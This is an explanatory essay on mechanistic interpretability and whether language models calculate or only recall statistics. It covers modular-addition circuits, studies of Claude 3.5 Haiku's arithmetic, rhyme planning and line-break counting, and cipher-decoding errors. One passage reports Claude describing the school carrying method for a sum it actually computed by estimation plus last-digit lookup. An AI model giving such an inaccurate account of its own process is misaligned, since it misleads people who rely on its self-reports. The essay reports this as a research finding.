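Interventions on the finished network support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the penalty by 70 per cent. The claim that this network gets its sums right by looking up training examples was roughly true early in training but false later.

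### The Clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this circle method the Clock, because people add hours in much the same way. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

A network works with lists of numbers, so it has to store each position as coordinates. Suppose that the dial has a radius of 1, and that the coordinates give the distance up from the centre and the distance to the right. The Clock then adds 10 and 3 like this:

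1. Find the coordinates of both numbers. For 10 they are 0.5 up and −0.87 right (that is, 0.87 to the left). For 3 they are 0 up and 1 right.
2. Combine them by multiplication, using the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The new "up" is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The new "right" is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. Compare the result with every hour on the dial. It matches 1 o'clock exactly, so 1 gets the top score of 1. The hours on either side, 12 and 2, get 0.87.

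In general, the score of a possible answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is greatest when *c* is the correct sum. The number *w* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the correct answer would score above 0.998, very close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds the scores. A wrong answer may lie next to the right one on one circle, but it is unlikely to be close on all five.

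### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply coordinates that come from two different tokens. Attention heads can do this, because the weight that a head gives to a token can depend on other tokens. Zhong and colleagues wondered what a transformer would do if its attention were fixed. They found that it used another method, which they named the Pizza because it works inside the circle, where the toppings would be. For 10 and 3 it goes as follows:

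1. Find the same coordinates as before.
2. Take the average of the two positions, which is 0.25 up and 0.07 right. This point is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, in the direction of half past twelve (15 degrees).
3. Double the angle. This gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

The method works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies in the direction halfway between 6 and 7, at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is 1 o'clock again.

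The network can double the angle without multiplying coordinates. If the midpoint is *u* up and *r* right, then |*u*| − |*r*| and (|*u* + *r*| − |*u* − *r*|)/√2 are roughly the coordinates of a point at twice the angle. For 10 and 3, these coordinates are 0.18 and 0.09, which put the point at 27 degrees, closest to 1 o'clock. The simple units in a transformer's other layers can easily compute absolute values. The trained network used a more complicated version of the same approximation.

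The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The closer two numbers are to being opposite each other, the weaker the score for the correct answer:

| Numbers added | Hours apart | Clock's score for the correct answer | Pizza's score for the correct answer |
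|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59, one with fixed attention and one with ordinary attention. Both transformers got every sum right, and the researchers used three kinds of evidence to distinguish them.

The first was gradient symmetry, which measures whether small changes to the positions of *a* and *b* affect an answer's score in the same way. Raising either number has the same effect on an average, but its effect on a product depends on the size of the other number. The symmetry was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

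They also checked whether the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers, as it does in the Pizza column of the table. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the distance accounts for almost all the variation in that score and near 1 if it accounts for almost none. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

Finally, they kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared its scores with the scores each formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula, though wrong for this network, did fairly well because the two formulas differ only by the factor for distance. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have seemed like decent support for the Clock.

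The networks also failed differently when Zhong and colleagues damaged them by removing circles. With three circles left, the ordinary network got every sum right, while the fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to 91.4 per cent. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right overall, and none right when the numbers were certain distances apart. This fits Marr's observation about how different algorithms fail.

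The two networks gave the same answers but with different levels of confidence. Distance irrelevance is calculated from the output scores, so someone who could see only those scores would have had a clue that the networks differed.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the measures switched fairly sharply from indicating Pizza to indicating Clock, with perfect accuracy on both sides of the switch. But of the networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed them along a line or a looping curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

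### One algorithm after all?

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each circle in a network gives less precise information than a remainder does, because it gives high scores to a group of answers that lie close together on it. When the scores from several circles are added up, one answer clearly has the highest total. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained followed this pattern.

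In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, analysing all the units tuned to the same frequency together. If the ordinary network had multiplied coordinates as the Clock does, the activity of these units should have formed a ring. Instead, it formed the filled disc that adding two positions produces, as in the Pizza network. The units' activity also depended on the distance between the numbers, which was supposed to be the mark of the Pizza. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, the researchers concluded that the two designs learn nearly the same thing, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

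They found a clearer difference in a network that receives the two positions side by side instead of added together. The activity of its units formed the surface of a doughnut, which represents each number separately. They count this as part of the same family because one can flatten the doughnut into the disc.

If they are right, the two networks in the best-known example of equal accuracy with different algorithms may use the same algorithm. This weakens the case that small changes in design lead to very different procedures, and suggests that someone who knows the task and the training set-up could sometimes predict the procedure. But the predicted procedure would not be a look-up table. Nobody in this dispute thinks the finished networks look up stored sums, and the networks correctly answer sums that were not in their training data.

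Arguing that the networks work alike required evidence from inside them, as did arguing that they differ. Equal performance still does not imply the same procedure, since the network that first memorised and later added had the same training accuracy at both stages.

Whether two procedures count as the same also depends on how much detail the description includes. A cash register that adds in base ten and one that adds in binary both carry digits from column to column, so they use the same method at one level of detail and different methods at a finer one. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method for searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different ways of storing the list of places to visit. They also place their algorithm at Marr's computational level. This seems too high, because "combine the clues from several circles"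 is a claim about how a network adds, and a network that looked up sums in a table would not fit it.

### Circuits in networks that behave alike

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a task even simpler than modular addition. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of memory units that records whether the count is odd or even.

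To do so, they had a network read two beginnings of a string, such as 010, with an odd number of 1s, and 110, with an even number. They copied the activity of some units from the second run into the first and let the network read the rest of the string. If those units carry the information, the network should answer as if it had read 110. In ten of the networks, the smallest group that worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

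These networks differ inside, but this doesn't show that they use different algorithms. All 30 might keep track of odd and even in the same way, with the information spread over more units in some than in others. They would then differ only at Marr's implementation level. The number of units also depends on the 90 per cent threshold. In one network it dropped from four to three between two stages of training only because the best group of three had crossed the threshold.

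He and colleagues also tested the original GPT-2 small and five models of the same size that differ from one another only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The models had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. GPT-2 needed three attention heads to carry the answer, and each of the other five needed two. With a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, two of those five also needed three.

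The two heads were a different pair in each of the five models. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and in all five models one head was in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. So the models may be more alike than the phrase "different circuits" suggests.

The strongest result in the paper concerns two artificial systems of four units each. In one, the units feed back into each other, while in the other, the signal passes along a chain. He and colleagues chose the settings so that, two steps after a given input, both systems produce each possible output with exactly the same probability. If an output has probability 0.7 in both, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of one system by 0.7/0.7 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. The same is true of every output, so even a million such trials would provide no evidence about which system is which. But recording one unit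 in the middle is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

He and colleagues prove that for every recurrent network of this kind, and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network that behaves the same at that delay. The match holds only at that delay, so observing the output at other times might distinguish the two. Real networks also rarely match this exactly. But the proof makes precise what the cash registers only illustrate, that some questions about mechanism can't be answered by observing behaviour within a given kind of test.

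Such questions can still be answered. He and colleagues examined seven publicly available chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Before the final tests, they registered 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough to carry the answer", along with the number of interventions each would take to establish. They certified 220, using a rule that had at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting any given false claim. With 100 prompts, the usual practice of estimating from a batch of prompts accepted claims 38 per cent of the time when they were false by half a percentage point.

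Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly, but the one with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two attention heads, while a smaller and a larger one each needed three. These claims cover which parts carry the answer at the last token, not the steps that produced it, so a certified circuit could be part of a look-up or of a cleverer procedure.

### Many explanations of one network

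So far we have assumed that there is a single correct answer to which procedure a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption on a network with two inputs and two layers of three units each, trained to switch on when exactly one input is on. The network is small enough for a computer to try every possible explanation of certain kinds.

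They first deleted parts of the network to see which of the remaining parts could do the task alone, and found 85 sub-networks that did it perfectly. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, such as "either input is on" or "both inputs are on", and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per sub-network.

A unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. Someone interpreting the unit could read it as "either" by drawing the line between 0 and 1, or as "both" by drawing it between 1 and 2.

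Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for the task and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They tested each match by checking that changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding units. They found 159 perfect matches, with several for each algorithm, so by the field's usual standards the same network was running two different algorithms.

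There are so many explanations partly because of the standards used to count them. A sub-network that can do the task alone may not be what the whole network relies on, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would also require a reason for leaving parts out. They count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which is reasonable if the question is where a computation happens but matters less if the question is what kind of computation it is. All this is compatible with He and colleagues' certificates that some group of heads is enough, because several groups can each be enough.

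Still, a network probably does not always have a single, well-defined algorithm. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give the same predictions using different underlying quantities.

If several algorithms fit a network equally well, researchers who say it "really" follows a particular rule are claiming more than they know. Calling the network "just statistics" doesn't avoid this problem, because "it really just combines associations" is also a claim about the procedure and requires the same kind of evidence. If nothing in the network determines which procedure it uses, that claim is no better supported than the alternatives.

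The task in this experiment is also unusually bad for distinguishing rules from tables, because it has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise). One correct rule is "the first input is on and the second is off, or the second is on and the first is off", which simply lists the two rows of the table where the answer is yes. Since there are no unseen cases, following the rule is nearly the same as looking up the answer in the table. For addition modulo 113, the table has 12,769 entries, while the circle method uses only five frequencies. Experiments on that task can distinguish the method from the table, even if they can't settle every detail of how the network combines the frequencies.

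### From toy tasks to language models

These experiments show that training on examples can produce a network that calculates, and that a perfect score isn't enough to tell when it has started to do so. They don't show how often this happens in language models. The network that learned to add modulo 113 had one task and went through the same few thousand sums thousands of times, with a constant penalty on large weights. A language model learns many tasks at once from untidy text, most of which it sees only a few times. It might add in one context and recall a memorised sum in another.

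It is also unclear whether the problem of too many explanations gets better or worse as networks grow. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, widening the layers from two units to five raised the typical number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on up to four logic tasks at once reduced it. Large language models have far more units, which might increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which might reduce it.

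## Studies of the inside of large language models

Unlike the small networks that learned to add, which had one task each, a large language model learns an enormous number of tasks. Many of its units respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so looking at a single unit often doesn't reveal what it does. Researchers have therefore built tools to find recognisable steps in a large network's activity and check whether those steps affect the output.

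### Finding a step and testing it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's units using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labeled each feature by looking at the pieces of text that activate it. Some features, for example, are active on text about Texas, and others just before the name of a capital city. The researchers then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced a particular answer.

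Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace shows a path from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skips Texas. Because the trace comes from a second network that imitates the original imperfectly, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the features for Texas in the original model and activating those for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". If the model had only stored how sentences about Dallas continue, there would have been no Texas step to replace.

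### Adding along two paths

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "95". Lindsey and colleagues found two sets of features working in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
3. Later features combine the two results and raise the probability of "95".

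The approximate path can be a few units out without changing the answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. The last-digit path relies on a small look-up table, in which the network has stored the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, as most people have memorised too.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that had memorised the citation might also have predicted 1995, but changing a feature for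 adding digits would not have changed its prediction to 1998.

"It predicts the next token" is true of both the sum and the citation, but this description omits that the same part of the network, which deals with the last digits of numbers, contributes to both.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace shows that the model did add 6 and 9, but it estimated the size of the whole sum instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a different process. The description "statistical" fits the explanation better than it fits the sum, because the explanation is what a person would typically write.

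### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening of a couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has "to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They had first guessed that a program that writes one token at a time would improvise rhymes, by writing most of a line and then choosing a last word that fits.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. They also affected the words leading up to the end of that line. The "rabbit" features raised the probability of "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal. Suppressing these features moved the model towards wording that suited "habit".

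In a further test on 25 poems, researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about grey clouds and rain, it wrote, "And all the world is wet and green." In the carrot poem, the intervention affected the rhyme only when it was made at the line break.

"Planning" is a reasonable word here if it means only that the network represents a later word and uses it to select earlier ones. The chain rule allows this but doesn't require it. The probability of "like" depends on how the line might end, but a network could get that probability right without settling on one ending. In this poem, researchers could find the ending and change it. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

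### Counting characters to predict a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a language model predicts line breaks. Much of the text in training data, such as old emails, computer code and court rulings, has lines of limited width. The line break is itself a token, so predicting where it comes is literally next-token prediction, whereas predicting a rhyme may seem like a special skill added to it.

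Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text is hard for a language model because tokens aren't labelled with their length in characters. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with a space before it and a full stop after it, so a line break should come first. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets this right, and it adapts to widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line of a document.

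Gurnee and colleagues traced the following steps:

1. Several attention heads estimate how many characters the current line has so far. Each starts from the number of tokens since the last line break, multiplies it by the average length of a token (about four characters), and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
2. A similar process estimates the width of earlier lines.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers to find how much room is left.
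4. Near the end of the network, the room left and the length of the likely next word together determine whether to predict a line break.

The network stores the character count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range. A curve also makes numbers easy to compare. An attention head can rotate the curve for "characters so far" until each count lines up with a slightly larger width on the curve for "line width". The count and the width then match best when the line is nearly full. One head can't measure every distance from the end of the line accurately, so the network uses several, each with a different rotation.

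The researchers tested this account by replacing the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average activity for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break before "aluminum". When they removed the six dimensions, predictions became much worse where a line break was due but hardly changed elsewhere.

The researchers also used the account to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads respond to the symbols "@@", which programmers' tools print where it makes sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the length of the line, interfered with these heads and disrupted the prediction of the line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. The exceptions were mostly pairs that also occur in code, such as ">>" and "}}".

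This procedure depends partly on statistics. The estimate of four characters per token is an average, and "@@" disrupts the procedure because of how it appears in training text. But the model uses the average to measure a length, which it then compares with another length. A table of word sequences could not do this, because a 50-character line is about twelve tokens long and new text usually has no exact match of that length.

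*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks at one fixed width. Removing the dimensions for the character count had no effect early in training, but the effect grew as the curve formed, at about the time the predictions became accurate. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared openly available models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they predict line breaks.

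### A bag of heuristics

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), concluded that language models do arithmetic without the kind of orderly program that these studies might suggest. It examined four openly available models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce correct answers to arithmetic problems. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these units to at least one narrow rule. One unit was strongly active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, when it contained a certain pattern of digits, or when the two numbers in the problem were the same.

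A simplified example shows how rules like these can produce an exact answer. The rule "between 150 and 180" leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. If another unit responds to answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 have support from both. A third unit, which responds to answers between 140 and 160, then gives 158 the most support, even though no single unit does the subtraction.

To test this, the researchers switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero.

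The method also makes errors that a proper subtraction procedure wouldn't. On the problems the model got wrong, slightly more rules applied than on the ones it got right, but they gave the correct answer less support. The researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. In the one model whose training they could follow, the rules accumulated gradually from the earliest stage at which it could do arithmetic, with no sudden change of method like the small network's switch from memorised sums to the circle method.

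Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Later studies of the same kind of model found more structure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that three models represent numbers on a helix, like the thread of a screw, so that a number's position reflects both its size and its remainders. The answer's position on the helix appears in later layers, and they infer that the models add by the Clock method. But the answer's presence on a helix doesn't show that the models computed it with the multiplications that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

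Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of units for the hundreds, tens and ones digits, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. While a model was adding 347 and 231, they replaced the activity of the ones-digit group with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer changed from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 33 to 68.5 per cent of additions, depending on the digit. Together, the groups made up about 60 per cent of the units in the layers concerned. The main experiments used only sums in which each column can be added independently, so they did not test carrying, which the school method needs to work in general.

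The narrow rules are not tied to one way of writing a problem either. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as plain sums, short stories and Python code, and found a core of important units that all three formats shared. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of about 50 shared units per layer from the successful attempt corrected over 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures come from the same circuit being in the wrong state, which seems too strong, because the copied activity may have carried the right answer with it. But the result shows that these units influence the answer in every format, which would be odd if they stored facts about particular strings of text.

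The disagreement over whether models use "heuristics" or an "algorithm" may partly be about how to describe the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model's representation of the character count can be described either as ten features covering overlapping ranges or as one smooth curve. Units that detect ranges and remainders could likewise be another way of describing a helix. The approximate and last-digit paths in Claude are built from narrow rules about ranges and endings, which Lindsey and colleagues also call heuristics.

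### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make good predictions without learning the principle behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. Like a language model, it learned by predicting what comes next in a sequence. It became very accurate at predicting where a planet would go.

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet follows its path because of a force that weakens with the square of its distance from the sun. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues gave it a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it extrapolated. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have predicted the other forces correctly. But the formula the researchers found to fit its predictions made no physical sense.

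*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses the history of astronomy to illustrate the difference between predicting and explaining. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton explained why they do. Five points fix the shape of an ellipse, so a transformer that can look back over a planet's path could continue it by fitting a curve, without representing gravity. On ordinary orbits, both methods do equally well on the prediction objective. *From Kepler to Newton* therefore looks to inductive bias to explain which method a model learns, and reports that the force law failed to appear even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

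This is the best evidence here for the deflationary side. It shows that accurate predictions don't prove a network has found the law that generated the data. But the network wasn't necessarily retrieving common sequences, since fitting an ellipse is also a calculation. The study also found that models that did better on its test of extrapolation did better when trained for new tasks that depend on the same underlying principles, so missing those principles can have practical consequences.

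### Whether a patchwork is statistical

If a statistical procedure is one that combines stored information about which tokens occur together, the units in the arithmetic studies don't quite fit that definition. "The answer is between 150 and 180" is a fact about the difference between two numbers, and it can hold for a pair that never appeared together in the training text. The way the network combines these facts is more like statistics, because each unit adds a weighted amount of support, much as a statistical model adds up evidence. But nearly every neural network adds up weighted inputs, including the three-unit one that carries out a rule of logic, so this can't be what makes a procedure statistical.

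Procedures also differ in how much they have to store for the range of cases they cover. A programmer who wants to add two whole numbers using only tables of stored answers could store every possible sum. A second option is to imitate Claude's two paths by rounding both numbers to the nearest multiple of 5, looking up the sum of the rounded numbers, and separately looking up the last digit of the true sum. Rounding changes each number by at most 2, so the rounded sum is within 4 of the true one. That leaves at most nine candidates, each with a different last digit. For 36 and 59, the rounded sum is 35 + 60 = 95, so the true sum is between 91 and 99, and the last digit picks out 95. The third option is the school method, which needs a table only for pairs of digits, with and without a carried 1.

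| Method | Stored answers for numbers up to 99 | Stored answers for numbers up to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| A table of every sum | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rounded sum and last digit | 541 | 40,501 |
| Column by column, with carrying | 200 | 200 |

All three methods use look-up, and all three give the right answer every time. The first is what people usually have in mind when they say that a model only remembers sums, and the third is what they mean by an algorithm. The second is somewhere in between, and there is no obvious point on the way from the first to the third where statistics stops and calculation begins. (Real networks don't store neat tables, so the numbers only illustrate the scale.)

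Where a model falls on this scale affects its behaviour. The school method works for numbers of any length, while the two-path method needs larger tables as the numbers get longer. A bag of rules with gaps will also fail on problems that look no harder than the ones it gets right. Critics therefore have a good case that the models Nikankin and colleagues studied hadn't learned subtraction in full generality, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the models were recalling what usually comes after "226 − 68 =".

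### How much remains unexplained

All these results come from a small selection of tasks. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they describe what they found as a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their traces also don't explain why attention heads attend to some tokens rather than others, which is sometimes an important part of the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Claude arrives at one line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens. More than one explanation of the same behavior may also pass the usual tests, as the experiments on tiny networks showed.

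In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They also say that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Guest and colleagues that the builders of neural networks already understand how the networks work.

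Two of the leading research teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey's two main reasons are that a complete account has proven difficult and that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so more of the work that matters can be found only by this kind of research.

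Some researchers are more hopeful. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the units of language models are easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. Each unit has an effect on relatively few occasions, and researchers can briefly describe what it does and predict when it will be active. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights.

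If that is right, it would remove a major obstacle, but knowing what each part responds to is not enough to know the procedure. Gurnee and colleagues began with dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell how they differed. They worked out the steps only after experimenting with specially prepared text. Nobody has done that work for most of what large language models do, so "it's just statistics" and "it has learned the real rules" are both guesses about those tasks.

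### What such findings could show about understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) ask what discoveries like these would mean for whether models understand anything. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three levels of understanding.

A network has the lowest level, the conceptual one, if a single internal feature connects the many ways something can appear. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible example when they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features were active each time. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using.

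Understanding the state of the world requires a model to connect features in ways that reflect facts, such as Dallas being in Texas, and to keep track of changes. The third level, which Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, requires a circuit that replaces a list of separate facts. The small network that switched from memorised sums to adding on circles is a clear example. The transformer trained on orbits seems to fall short of this level for gravity, whatever regularities it found in the orbits' shapes. Arithmetic by many narrow rules is harder to place, since each rule covers many sums but not all of them.

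Someone can accept all of these findings and still deny that the models understand, by defining understanding differently. Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as working out what the speaker meant to communicate, and finding a circuit that adds last digits doesn't show whether a model can do that. The findings do count against the narrower claim that the models contain only associations between words.

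Beckmann and Queloz don't think this makes the models like people. They stress that a network often runs several mechanisms for the same task side by side, as with the two paths for addition, or the shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. So they would rather ask how these systems work than whether they understand, yes or no. Finding a general method inside a model also doesn't show that the model will use it on the next question, since it may use a shortcut instead.

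## Behavioural tests: when the statistical description predicts errors

For most of what large language models do, the only evidence so far is which questions a model gets right and what mistakes it makes on the others. Even where this behaviour can't settle which procedure a model uses, it can show whether calling the model "statistical" helps predict what it will do.

Calling a chatbot "statistical" explains its mistakes only if the description predicts something that rival descriptions don't and that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a list of 29 letters and it counts 30. Saying that the chatbot is just statistics doesn't explain the mistake, because if it had counted correctly, the same person could have said that it had picked up counting from the statistics of text.

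The description "the model counts better when the answer is a number that people often write" meets this standard. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, counted letters correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 and 17 per cent of the time when there were 29. The description predicts that 30 will be easier because people write "30" much more often than "29". A rival description, that counting gets harder as lists get longer, predicts that 29 will be very slightly easier.

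The bias probably also contributed to the 97 per cent, because a model that tends to answer "30" whenever a list is roughly that long will be right when there are 30 letters.

### From the training objective to a prediction

The counting result is one of a larger set of experiments that McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They reasoned as biologists do about animals. Clark's nutcrackers live on seeds they buried months earlier, so one would expect them to remember places better than related birds that depend less on buried food, and they do. McCoy and colleagues likewise asked what to expect of a system trained mostly to predict Internet text.

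Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output after a given input:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so the best candidate has the largest product of the other two terms. P(input | output) measures how well the candidate fits the input, and P(output) measures how likely the candidate is as text, regardless of the input.

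One task was to decode a simple cipher, rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. "Owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so the fit should be perfect for that decoding and zero for all others, and it shouldn't matter how likely the decoded text is. But a network's estimates are seldom exactly zero. If it gives even a slight fit to a decoding with one wrong letter, it can choose a more likely word over the correct one.

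In one test sentence, the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With some invented numbers for the last word, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Fit with "bjy" | Probability after "a bridge of their" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| own | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The odds favour "own" over "owl" by about 33 to 1, although "owl" fits the code far better, and GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues had written a set of such sentences, each with one unlikely word that closely resembled a likely one. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 also changed "otters" to "others" in "collaborate with otters" and "beige" to "big" in "a very beige responsibility". Here the statistical description predicted the particular wrong answer, which is much harder than predicting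 that there would be some errors.

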